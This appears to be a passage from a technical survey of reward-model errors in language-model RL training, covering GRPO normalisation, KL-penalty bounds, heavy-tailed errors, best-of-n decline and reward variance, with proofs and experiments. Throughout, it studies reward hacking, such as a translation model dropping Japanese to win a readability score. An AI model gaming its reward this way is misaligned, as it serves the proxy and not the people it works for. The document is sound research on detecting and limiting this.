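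When a question has two possible answers, where GRPO training settles depends on β, the reference policy and which answer scores higher, but not on the size of the gap between the scores. The higher-scoring answer ends up with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²). At β = 0.04, cited as the default in a widely used training library, that minimum is 99.8%, whether the gap is 10 points or a thousandth of a point. If the reward model's small gaps are mostly noise, GRPO will train on that noise as strongly as it trains on large gaps.

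*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports a severe training failure in a recommendation model whose reward for a suggestion was the share of people who named that item. When only one suggestion in a group scores above zero, it gets the same advantage whether one person in 40 named it or all 40 did. In one run with this reward, the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally once the researchers controlled the length of its output, and they describe the problem as a worst case rather than a typical outcome.

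The effect of the division is clearest when the exact size of the reward carries information. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a language model to forecast events, using two rewards that are each highest on average when the model reports its true probability. It tested each reward with and without the division. Accuracy was about the same either way, but with the division the probabilities became steadily worse, mainly because they were too extreme.

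Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, Bay and Yearick prove that the multiplier on GRPO's update is the standard deviation, and that without the division it would be the standard deviation squared. The square shrinks faster when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, so GRPO gives such prompts relatively more weight. On a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculate that extremely easy or hard problems supply 24.7% of the training signal with the division and 13.9% without it. In a group of eight answers with one correct, the correct answer's advantage is 2.65 with the division and 0.875 without it. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a difference of up to ten times for groups of 64 to 128.

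Researchers disagree about how much the choice of normalisation matters in practice. Hu and colleagues trained policies against a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to about 700,000 comparisons. With GRPO, the reward and the KL divergence both rose quickly, which they read as a sign of reward hacking. But GRPO scored 46.8 on their test of chat quality and their own batch-normalised method scored 46.7, so the larger KL divergence did no visible harm on that test. *Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends a compromise that subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the batch's standard deviation. This cancels any constant added to all of a prompt's rewards without enlarging tiny gaps between them. *Magistral* (2025) compared normalising over the group, normalising over part of the batch and not normalising, and found no significant difference in performance.

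### Size errors when the ranking is correct

When a reward model ranks every response correctly, errors in the size of its scores affect how fast training goes and which prompts or objectives it favours. The size of the scores can also determine how much harm ranking mistakes do, even if there are only a few.

In the first example, two prompts each have two responses, with true rewards of 0 and 1. The reward model scores them 5 and 6 on one prompt and −5 and −4 on the other. Every score is off by 5, so the squared errors add up to 100. The squared distances of the true rewards from their mean add up to 1, so pooled R-squared is 1 − 100 = −99. For any β, the KL-penalised optimum is still exactly the policy that the true rewards would give. Ranking accuracy is 100%, and R-squared is 1 after subtracting each prompt's average.

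RLOO and GRPO would also train exactly as if the scores were correct, but batch normalisation without a baseline for each prompt would not. It would turn the four scores into about 0.9, 1.1, −1.1 and −0.9, so any response to the first prompt would look good and any response to the second would look bad. These shifts cancel on average, because the probabilities for a prompt add up to one, but they add noise to every update. Normalisation would also shrink the gap between the better and the worse response to 0.2, compared with 2 for correct scores. If the program subtracts the KL penalty after this step, the penalty is in effect ten times too strong.

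On any prompt where the reward model ranks responses perfectly, the KL-penalised optimum is at least as good as the reference policy, however distorted the sizes of the scores are. The optimum multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its score, so truly better responses get larger factors and the average true reward cannot fall. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), as β approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring responses that the reference policy can produce, and with a perfect ranking those are the best ones.

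Errors in the size of rewards can still waste training. One network handles all prompts, so prompts with exaggerated gaps between rewards take up more of each update. Where the gaps are too small, progress is slow because the spread of the rewards limits the size of the gradient, as Razin and colleagues prove.

The same problem arises when developers add several rewards together. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues prove in *MO-GRPO* (2025) that the more a reward varies, the more closely GRPO's advantages follow it. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. GRPO doesn't correct this imbalance because it standardises only the total reward. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adds that the reward with the largest scale can also dominate the standard deviation that GRPO divides by.

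Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. A separate AI judge preferred the trained model's output to the original model's in only 35.6% of cases. When the researchers standardised each reward before adding them, the figure rose to 68.8%. Both ranking and scale contributed to the problem. The readability measure wrongly gave a high score to text that wasn't Japanese, and the larger spread of its scores gave that error more influence.

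### Size errors when one ranking is wrong

In the second example, a prompt has 1,000 equally likely responses, with true rewards spaced evenly from 0 to 1. The reward model scores 999 of them correctly but gives the worst response the highest score.

Of the 499,500 possible pairs, 999 are in the wrong order, so ranking accuracy is 99.8%. Spearman's correlation is 0.994. Both figures are the same whether the worst response scores 1.01 or 1,000,000.

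The KL-penalised optimum depends heavily on that score. With β = 0.1, it behaves as follows.

| Score of the worst response | Its probability | Average true reward | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.1% | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 1.46 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 99.5% | 0.004 | 0.95 |

The reference policy's average true reward is 0.5. At a score of 1.01, the optimised policy's average is much higher, and the error barely reduces it. At a score of 2, the optimised policy gives the worst possible response nearly every time.

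A low reference probability gives only limited protection against a bad response with a high score. In the formula for the optimum, a score higher by β × log(N) offsets a response being N times less likely. With β = 0.1, a response that is a thousand times rarer needs only 0.69 more points to make up the difference. If the bad response had a reference probability of one in a million, it would still take half of the optimum's probability at a score of about 2.15. A benchmark that samples a few responses per prompt would almost certainly not include it.

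Best-of-64 returns the worst response whenever it is among the 64 draws, which happens 6% of the time however large its score is. The average true reward is about 0.92. The loss in true reward depends on the number of draws, n, rather than the size of the score. With n = 1,000, the worst response would be among the draws 63% of the time.

RLOO and GRPO fall between these cases in their early steps. Suppose the bad response is in a group of eight, and the other seven have evenly spread scores that average 0.5. The bad response's RLOO advantage is 0.51 if it scores 1.01 and 1.5 if it scores 2, so the higher score makes the update about three times as strong. Its GRPO advantage is about 1.5 at the lower score and 2.4 at the higher one, and it cannot exceed 2.65 at any score.

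That limit slows the damage but doesn't prevent it. Under Vojnovic and Yun's condition for very large groups, with β again 0.1, GRPO settles on a policy that gives the worst response about 98% of the probability when it scores 1.01 and 99% when it scores 2. As the policy narrows, the division enlarges the remaining gaps and weakens the penalty, so even a response that scores only 0.01 higher eventually gets most of the probability. GRPO therefore makes a small error in the reward nearly as harmful as a large one. A real run might never reach that policy, because it first has to sample the worst response, which would appear in fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight from the reference policy.

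R-squared falls only from 0.99 to 0.95 as the policy goes from good to useless, because it averages the squared error over all 1,000 responses. Adding 0.063 to every correct score would also lower it to 0.95 but leave the optimum unchanged. The KL divergence of the trained policy is more informative, rising from 1.3 nats when the worst response scores 1.01 to 6.9 when it scores 2, which is close to the maximum possible with 1,000 equally likely responses. But it can be measured only after training has moved the policy, and it measures how far the policy has moved, not whether the responses are any good.

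## Proofs that small average error can permit large losses

Developers measure a reward model's error as an average over a fixed set of responses. Training changes which responses the policy writes, so an error that barely affects the average can dominate the result, as one misjudged response in 1,000 did in the example above. Researchers have proved, under several sets of assumptions, how large the losses can become.

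### Average error and rare responses

If a reward model's mean squared error over the reference policy's responses to a prompt is ε, its error on a response with reference probability p can be as large as √(ε/p), because that response adds p times its squared error to the average. If ε is 0.01, a response that the reference policy writes once in a million times can score 100 points too high. In the KL-penalised optimum with β = 0.1, about 1.4 extra points are enough to offset that rarity, because they multiply the response's probability relative to others by about a million.

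The trained policy's own average error also has an upper limit, which follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

average error under the trained policy ≤ √(ε × (1 + χ²))

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is based on the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. It equals the average of this ratio over the trained policy's responses, minus one. If a policy draws evenly from one tenth of the reference policy's responses, the ratio is 10 for each of them, so χ² is 9 and the KL divergence is 2.3 nats. If it draws from one thousandth of them, χ² is 999 and the KL divergence is 6.9 nats. A few extra nats of KL divergence can therefore raise the limit on the error many times over.

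A low enough average error guarantees a good policy, but how low depends on the rarest response that training might find. Ruling out an error above 2 points on any response with a probability of one in a million requires a mean squared error below 0.000004. Most texts a language model could write have probabilities far below one in a million, so no realistic test set could establish such a guarantee.

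### A correlation that training can break

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) require a proxy to have a positive Pearson correlation, r, with the true reward over the reference policy's behaviour. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. An earlier definition of an unhackable proxy fit only multiples of the true reward, which made it too strict to be useful.

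Laidlaw and colleagues ran one of their tests in a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is minus the total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when the cars drive as people do. When the cars were trained on the proxy alone, they blocked a motorway entrance, which let motorway traffic flow freely while everyone on the ramp waited. The true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,400.

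Their main theorem limits how bad the outcome can be:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Each gain is the trained policy's average reward minus the reference policy's, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. The proof subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy reward, with both in standard units, which leaves a remainder with variance 1 − r² over the reference policy's responses. Training can raise the average of this remainder by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), so any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

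Suppose the correlation r is 0.9 and the proxy scores follow a normal distribution. A policy that draws only from the top tenth of responses by proxy score has a proxy gain of 1.75, and the theorem guarantees a true gain of about 0.5. For the top hundredth, the proxy gain rises to 2.67, but the lower bound on the true gain falls to −1.9, so the policy could be far worse than the reference policy. The theorem stops guaranteeing a true gain at about the top 4%, or 3.2 nats. Even with a correlation of 0.99, it stops at about the top 0.2%, or 6.2 nats. For comparison, Gao and colleagues took best-of-n to about 10 nats.

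Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, looked for the worst true reward that is compatible with a given correlation. The resulting bound is

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

In the example, this bound is 0.52 for the top tenth and −1.8 for the top hundredth, and it reaches zero at the same point as the earlier bound. Because it is the true minimum, the correlation alone cannot give a stronger guarantee. Both bounds also require that the trained policy write only responses to which the reference policy gives nonzero probability. If it writes any others, as Liu and colleagues point out, the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward can be.

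Pearson's correlation depends on the order of the scores and partly on their size. An inflated top score lowers it even when the ranking is perfect, so the bound can allow for a loss that would never occur at the KL-penalised optimum.

Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that developers should penalise χ² divergence instead of KL divergence, because χ² rises much faster when a policy often produces responses that the reference policy almost never produces. They tested this on a language model, with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The true reward was 16.4 for the reference policy, 9.2 after training without a penalty, 16.8 with the best KL penalty and 16.9 with the best χ² penalty. In this experiment, using a penalty mattered much more than the choice between the two.

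The choice of penalty may matter more for agents that act over many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing changes in action probabilities cannot guarantee an improvement for such agents, whatever divergence the penalty uses. Small changes to individual actions can add up and lead the agent into situations that the reference policy rarely reaches.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

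Correlation summarises the whole score distribution in one number, while Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the distribution's upper end. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask when a KL penalty keeps optimisation from increasing the error instead of the true reward. This depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

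If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy achieves any average proxy reward, however high, at any KL divergence, however small. The proof constructs one. Choose a high score t and raise the total probability of responses scoring above it to c/t, leaving everything else in proportion. These responses add at least about c to the average, because each scores more than t. The KL divergence is at most about

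(c/t) × log(1 / P(score > t))

Suppose that the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Raising the probability of scores above a million to one in a million then adds at least one point to the average proxy reward, with a KL divergence from the original distribution of only about 0.00003 nats. With a higher t, the same gain requires even less divergence. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one grows roughly as t²/2, so the required divergence rises with t and this method fails.

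The new policy produces almost exactly the same output as the reference policy, except in one response in a million, so the average true reward hardly changes if the true reward is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Light-tailed errors can be harmless. If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the average true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar contrast between heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors, under slightly stronger conditions, for a procedure that accepts any response whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold.

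The theorem on heavy tails shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. With a fixed penalty, Kwa and colleagues expect the proxy reward and the KL divergence to grow together, which may still improve the true reward. They are more worried about training that caps the KL divergence or holds it at a target. In their simple model of such training, a policy already at its KL limit can still raise its proxy reward by making rare hacks more extreme, but it must then either hack less often or let the quality of its responses fall. Once the proxy reward is high, letting quality fall increases the proxy reward far more than hacking less often does.

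A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. Applying the logistic function to the scores would bound them without changing any ranking, so this failure comes from the size of the scores, and ranking accuracy cannot detect it. But any poor responses that large errors have put at the top would stay there. Bounding also has a drawback when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, bounded rewards would give a trading program no incentive to avoid huge losses.

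Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution, but the distribution of its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens was ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also ran an automated search for high-scoring text. The best result scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the natural logarithm of its probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would raise its average score by 0.02 points and its KL divergence from the Llama model by 13 nats.

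These reward models therefore appear light-tailed, although the search covered a tiny share of possible texts. But light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality should not produce the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the scores fell because error and true quality are not independent. Optimising for high error may favour features of a response that people dislike. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

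In their example of errors that depend on quality, the errors are unbiased and have no heavy tail. True quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Responses within one standard deviation of the average get a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get an accurate score. A score above 6 is then about a million times as likely to come from a mediocre response with a large positive error as from an outstanding response. The average quality of responses scoring above a threshold stays below 1 however high the threshold is. With independent errors of the same kind, it would grow without limit as the threshold rose.

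### Mistakes among the best responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, study errors of order alone. They assume that true rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 over the reference policy's responses, and that the reward model gives out the same set of values but assigns some of them to the wrong responses. The distribution of scores never changes, so the KL divergence of the optimal policy depends only on β. Its average true reward is

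∫ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du

where u is a score, f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of the response with that score, and both integrals run from 0 to 1. The exponential makes mistakes at the top count most. With β = 0.1, the highest score has about 150 times the weight of the middle one.

The table applies the formula to reward models that order one part of the responses backwards and the rest correctly. The KL divergence is 1.3 nats at β = 0.1 and 2.9 nats at β = 0.02, and the reference policy's average true reward is 0.5.

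| Part in reverse order | Ranking accuracy | R² | True reward, β = 0.1 | True reward, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Best 10% | 99% | 0.996 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Best 50% | 75% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Worst 60% | 64% | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Worst 90% | 19% | −1.92 | 0.64 | 0.97 |

The reward model that reverses the order of the best half gets three quarters of all pairs right, but at β = 0.02 the policy trained on it is barely better than the reference policy. The one that reverses the order of the worst 90% gets only 19% of pairs right and trains a nearly ideal policy. R-squared is also higher for the first reward model, so measuring the level of the scores would not have helped. Zhang and colleagues find that a reward model that orders the top 40% correctly comes close to the best possible result, however badly it orders the rest.

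Reversing the order of only the best 10% of responses does limited damage, because every response that moves up is still among that 10%. A large loss requires poor responses with very high scores. The theorem also doesn't cover inflated scores, since every reward model in it produces the same distribution of scores.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics, lists of criteria that another language model checks to calculate a reward. They refined each rubric by having a model explain the difference between two responses, which came from a strong model in one version and a weaker model in the other. They treated GPT-4.1's judgments as correct and counted ties as mistakes. The rubrics' accuracy on good responses rose from 40.3% to 45.8% with the strong pair and to 42.2% with the weaker pair. On poor responses, the weaker pair led to higher accuracy, 67.9% against 66.7%.

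The rubrics that were more accurate on good responses produced better policies. On health questions, the policy trained with them beat a fixed opponent in 26.5% of comparisons, against 22.4% for the policy trained with the less accurate rubrics. They also produced better policies on general and financial questions. However, refining the rubrics with four diverse pairs of strong responses gave the best policies but slightly lower accuracy on good responses than refining with four less diverse pairs.

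### Best-of-n and the shape of the noise

For best-of-n, the importance of the top scores follows from an exact formula. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give each response a quantile u, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower. If Q(u) is the average true reward at quantile u, then the average true reward of the chosen response is

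V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du

with the integral again running from 0 to 1. A response at quantile u wins if the other n − 1 all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1), and any of the n draws can be the winner. With n = 64, nearly half the weight falls on the top 1% of scores.

Gui and colleagues also prove that drawing more responses can lower the average true reward only if Q falls somewhere. Where Q falls determines the n at which the average starts to drop. If two reward models differ only in the top 0.01% of their rankings, their best-of-16 results can differ by at most 0.16% of the range of true rewards. For best-of-10,000, the limit is 63%. A test with 32 responses per prompt therefore cannot show that best-of-1,000 is safe.

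Whether Q falls depends on the noise in the scores. Suppose half the responses are correct and have a true reward of 1, and the other half are wrong and have a true reward of 0. Each response's score is its true reward plus noise. The table gives the probability that a response with a given score is correct. In the first three columns of results, the noise is independent of correctness and has a scale of 1. In the last column, the noise is normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for correct responses and 2 for wrong ones.

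| Score | Normal noise | Laplace noise | Student's t noise (3 degrees of freedom) | Wider noise for wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% | under 0.1% |

A high score can come from a correct response with some noise or from a wrong response with one more point of noise. If the noise is normally distributed, the extra point becomes less plausible as the score rises, so a very high score is strong evidence of a correct response. If the noise follows a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall exponentially, the extra point is equally implausible at every high score, and best-of-n improves up to a plateau as n grows. If the noise follows Student's t distribution, which is heavy-tailed, the extra point is barely less likely at extreme scores. The highest scores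 then provide almost no evidence of correctness, and the average result of best-of-n falls back toward that of a random draw.

In the last column, the wrong responses have the widest noise, so they supply nearly all of the extreme scores. Gui and colleagues prove that with normal noise, best-of-n converges on whichever level of true reward has the widest noise. If that is the worst level, drawing enough responses makes the result worse than choosing at random.

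They checked these predictions in simulations with n up to 512 and true rewards spread evenly over a fixed range. With Student's t noise of 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, quality rose and then fell at every correlation between score and true reward that they tried, from 0.5 to 0.95. A higher correlation delayed the fall and made it smaller. At 2.5 degrees of freedom, it moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of the true reward.

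In another set of simulations, the noise was about seven times as wide for the worst responses as for the best. At four of the six correlations, quality peaked and then fell. At the lowest correlation, 0.5, it ended below that of a randomly chosen response. At 0.8, the reward model had a ranking accuracy of 82.8%, which would look respectable on a benchmark, but quality still peaked at n = 32 responses and then fell by 0.6 standard deviations by n = 512.

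Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the decline begins. They treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both groups have normally distributed scores, reward hacking occurs when correct responses have the higher mean, m_c > m_w, but wrong ones have the larger standard deviation, s_w > s_c. The best wrong response catches up at roughly

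n* = exp((m_c − m_w)² / (2(s_w − s_c)²))

Suppose one reward model scores correct responses 1 point higher than wrong ones on average, with standard deviations of 1 for correct responses and 1.25 for wrong ones. It puts 73% of correct–wrong pairs in the right order, and its n* is about 3,000. A second model separates the means by 2 points, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Its accuracy is higher, at 81%, but its n* is only about 7. The formula for n* is rough at such small values, but the difference between the two models is large. Pairwise accuracy determines only whether best-of-2 beats a single response.

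Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong ones often had larger variance. Yano and colleagues consider this a sign that reward hacking may be frequent. However, a larger variance predicts only that quality will fall eventually, and n* may be far larger than the number of responses anyone would draw.

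### How often best-of-n fails on real responses

Gui and colleagues measured the decline directly on a public collection with 32 responses per prompt from four language models. The collection covers mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming. They tested 13 reward models on each of the five tasks, for a total of 65 combinations. For each combination, they calculated a tail statistic, which is the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring responses minus the share among all 32.

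The statistic was negative in 6 of the 65 combinations, all of them in programming. For one reward model, InternLM2-7B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct program 17 percentage points less often than choosing at random. The wrong programs at the top looked polished, since they were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to include documentation. Only one of the six combinations, with Eurus-RM-7B, showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall, peaking at n = 2 and losing 6 points by n = 32.

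Gui and colleagues also scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems with four reward models, and found no statistically clear decline in accuracy when the models read the question and answer as usual. When they gave one of these models, Tulu-3 8B, only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen 6 points by n = 256. When they replaced the question with a placeholder and kept the usual chat format, there was no longer a clear decline. The unusual format, rather than the missing question, may therefore have caused the decline.

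Ranking accuracy would have flagged the same failures. It ranged from 39% to 54% in the six bad combinations, so those reward models ranked programs about as well as random guessing or worse. Gui and colleagues split each combination's prompts in half, used one half to decide whether to limit n, and measured the benefit on the other. A limit clearly helped in 9 of 130 cases. The tail statistic predicted these cases with an AUC of 0.983 and ranking accuracy with an AUC of 0.972, a difference that could be due to chance. A measure based on the spread of the top scores had an AUC of 0.355, worse than guessing.

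Best-of-n never uses the size of a score, so the proofs give no reason to replace measures of order with measures of score size for this method. They do show that an average over all pairs can miss mistakes at the top of the ranking. On these pools the average was enough, because the reward models that failed at the top also ranked badly overall. With enough responses per prompt, developers can check the top of the ranking using the same correct and wrong labels they need for ranking accuracy.

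## Proofs and training tests on the spread of rewards

A reward model whose scores are very close together can slow training, even if it ranks every response correctly and the policy never exploits it. Razin and colleagues proved how strongly small gaps between scores limit the speed of policy gradient training, and tested the effect on language models.

### Reward variance

Reward variance is the variance of the proxy reward over the policy's responses to one prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the rewards of two independently drawn responses. If the policy has two equally likely responses, with rewards of 3 and 2, the reward variance is 0.25. Reward gaps between responses that the policy almost never writes add very little to the variance.

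Tripling every score multiplies the variance by nine, so the raw variance mostly reflects a reward model's units. To remove the units, Razin and colleagues draw 10 responses to each of 500 prompts from the initial policy, subtract the average of the 5,000 scores, and divide by their standard deviation. The total variance is then 1. Part of it comes from differences between the prompts' averages, and the rest, which is the reward variance, comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. A reward variance of 0.3 means that about 30% of the variation is between responses to the same prompt. The other 70% is between prompts, which doesn't help the policy learn how to answer any of them. Adding a different constant to each prompt's scores usually lowers the normalised reward variance, even though the gaps between responses to the same prompt stay the same.

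### Why low variance slows training

The simplest policy has one adjustable number, a logit, for each possible response, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Raising the logit of response y changes the average reward at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is the response's probability and r(y) its score. These rates together form the gradient, which policy gradient methods follow. The gradient's squared length is the sum of π(y)² × (r(y) − average reward)². Because π(y)² is never larger than π(y), this sum is at most the reward variance. The gradient is therefore no longer than the standard deviation of the rewards. If all likely responses score about the same, the objective is flat, and no small change to the policy improves the average reward much.

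*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proved that the gradient also vanishes for language models, which choose a response token by token, and that PPO has the same problem. However, a gradient that starts small could still grow quickly. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that low variance also makes the higher derivatives small, and these determine how fast the gradient can change. The policy then moves slowly, so its average true reward rises slowly too. The time t for any average reward, proxy or true, to rise by a chosen amount satisfies

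t ≥ C / (8L²J²) × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Here L is the maximum response length in tokens, and J measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. C is below one and depends on the chosen increase and the KL coefficient. Dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies the minimum time by 10. For the simple policy with one logit per response, the minimum time grows with the inverse square root of the variance, so the same change multiplies it by about 32.

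The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. It describes how the minimum time scales but can't predict the length of a real run, because the factor 8L² alone is over two million for 512-token responses. J could also grow during training and offset the low variance, although Razin and colleagues see no sign of this in their experiments. Conversely, *MMR1* (2025) proves that with the basic policy gradient method, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance, and uses this result to choose training prompts.

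### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model can rank responses accurately however small the gaps between its scores. Razin and colleagues use this to construct two extreme reward models. The first ranks every response correctly, but all its scores lie between 0 and 1/T. The variance of its scores is therefore at most 1/T², so the minimum training time grows in proportion to T, which can be any number. The second gives a score of 1 to a single good response and low scores to the rest, which it ranks in reverse order. With 1,000 possible responses, it orders no more than 0.2% of pairs correctly. Yet its training time is at most proportional to one divided by the good response's initial probability. If the initial policy writes that response fairly often, the second model trains it faster than the perfectly accurate one.

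A more general version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, so high accuracy does not in itself make a reward model slow to improve a policy. The theorem concerns how long a policy takes to improve by a fixed amount, not how good it is after long training.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose responses A and B are equally good. One reward model gives 1 to A and −1 to everything else, and another does the same for B. For a policy that often produces A and hardly ever produces B, the first reward model has high variance and the second has almost none. If the policy instead produces B often and A rarely, the second reward model has higher variance and is better for training.

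### Training with a perfectly accurate but flat reward

Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO for six epochs on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and responses. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM. The proxies differed in the share of prompts, from 0% to 100%, for which the compared responses came from the policy rather than from UltraFeedback. The sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores divided by 1,000 on half the prompts, which left every ranking unchanged.

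| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
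| ArmoRM (true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the shrunk version of ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. Accuracy cannot explain this, because the true reward has perfect accuracy. But with longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models also reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence from the initial policy.

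The differences among the five proxies are harder to interpret because their variance and their accuracy on the policy's own responses rise together. Either could explain why the policy learned faster with some proxies than with others.

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment in four variants. The table shows each measure's Pearson correlation with the gain in true reward after one epoch, across the six reward models. The last column uses the average of variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both kinds of responses.

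| Experiment | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, another true reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, another normalisation | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Variance alone predicted the true gain well only in the main experiment. With six reward models, correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.45 by chance, so most of the values in the first two columns are weak evidence. The combined measure did better in every experiment except one, in which the five proxies had almost the same variance, between 0.69 and 0.76.

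The fifth experiment divided each reward model's scores by their typical spread within a prompt. Every reward model then started with the same average variance, so differences in average spread can't have caused the remaining differences in training, but differences in how the spread was distributed across prompts could have. For half the prompts, the shrunk ArmoRM's scores are nearly flat within each prompt, and rescaling all its scores together doesn't change that.

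Variance correlated more strongly with the gain in proxy reward, with coefficients of 0.66 to 0.98. This correlation is partly arithmetic, because the same change in the policy raises the proxy reward more when the scores are further apart.

### Different policies, different best reward models

In a second set of experiments, Razin and colleagues trained six policies with four public reward models. The first row of the table gives each reward model's score on RewardBench, an accuracy benchmark, and the other rows give the gain in true reward after two epochs. All policies except the two Instruct models were first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback.

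| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (RewardBench score) | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
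| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was best for training four of the six policies, though for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct its lead was smaller than the variation between runs. For Llama-3.2-1B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly best, despite scoring 16 points lower on the benchmark. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gain in proxy reward each time. High variance speeds up training towards whatever the reward model scores highly, even when those scores are wrong. RM-Gemma-2B ranked only 64% to 68% of the policies' response pairs correctly, so it was never the best reward model for training.

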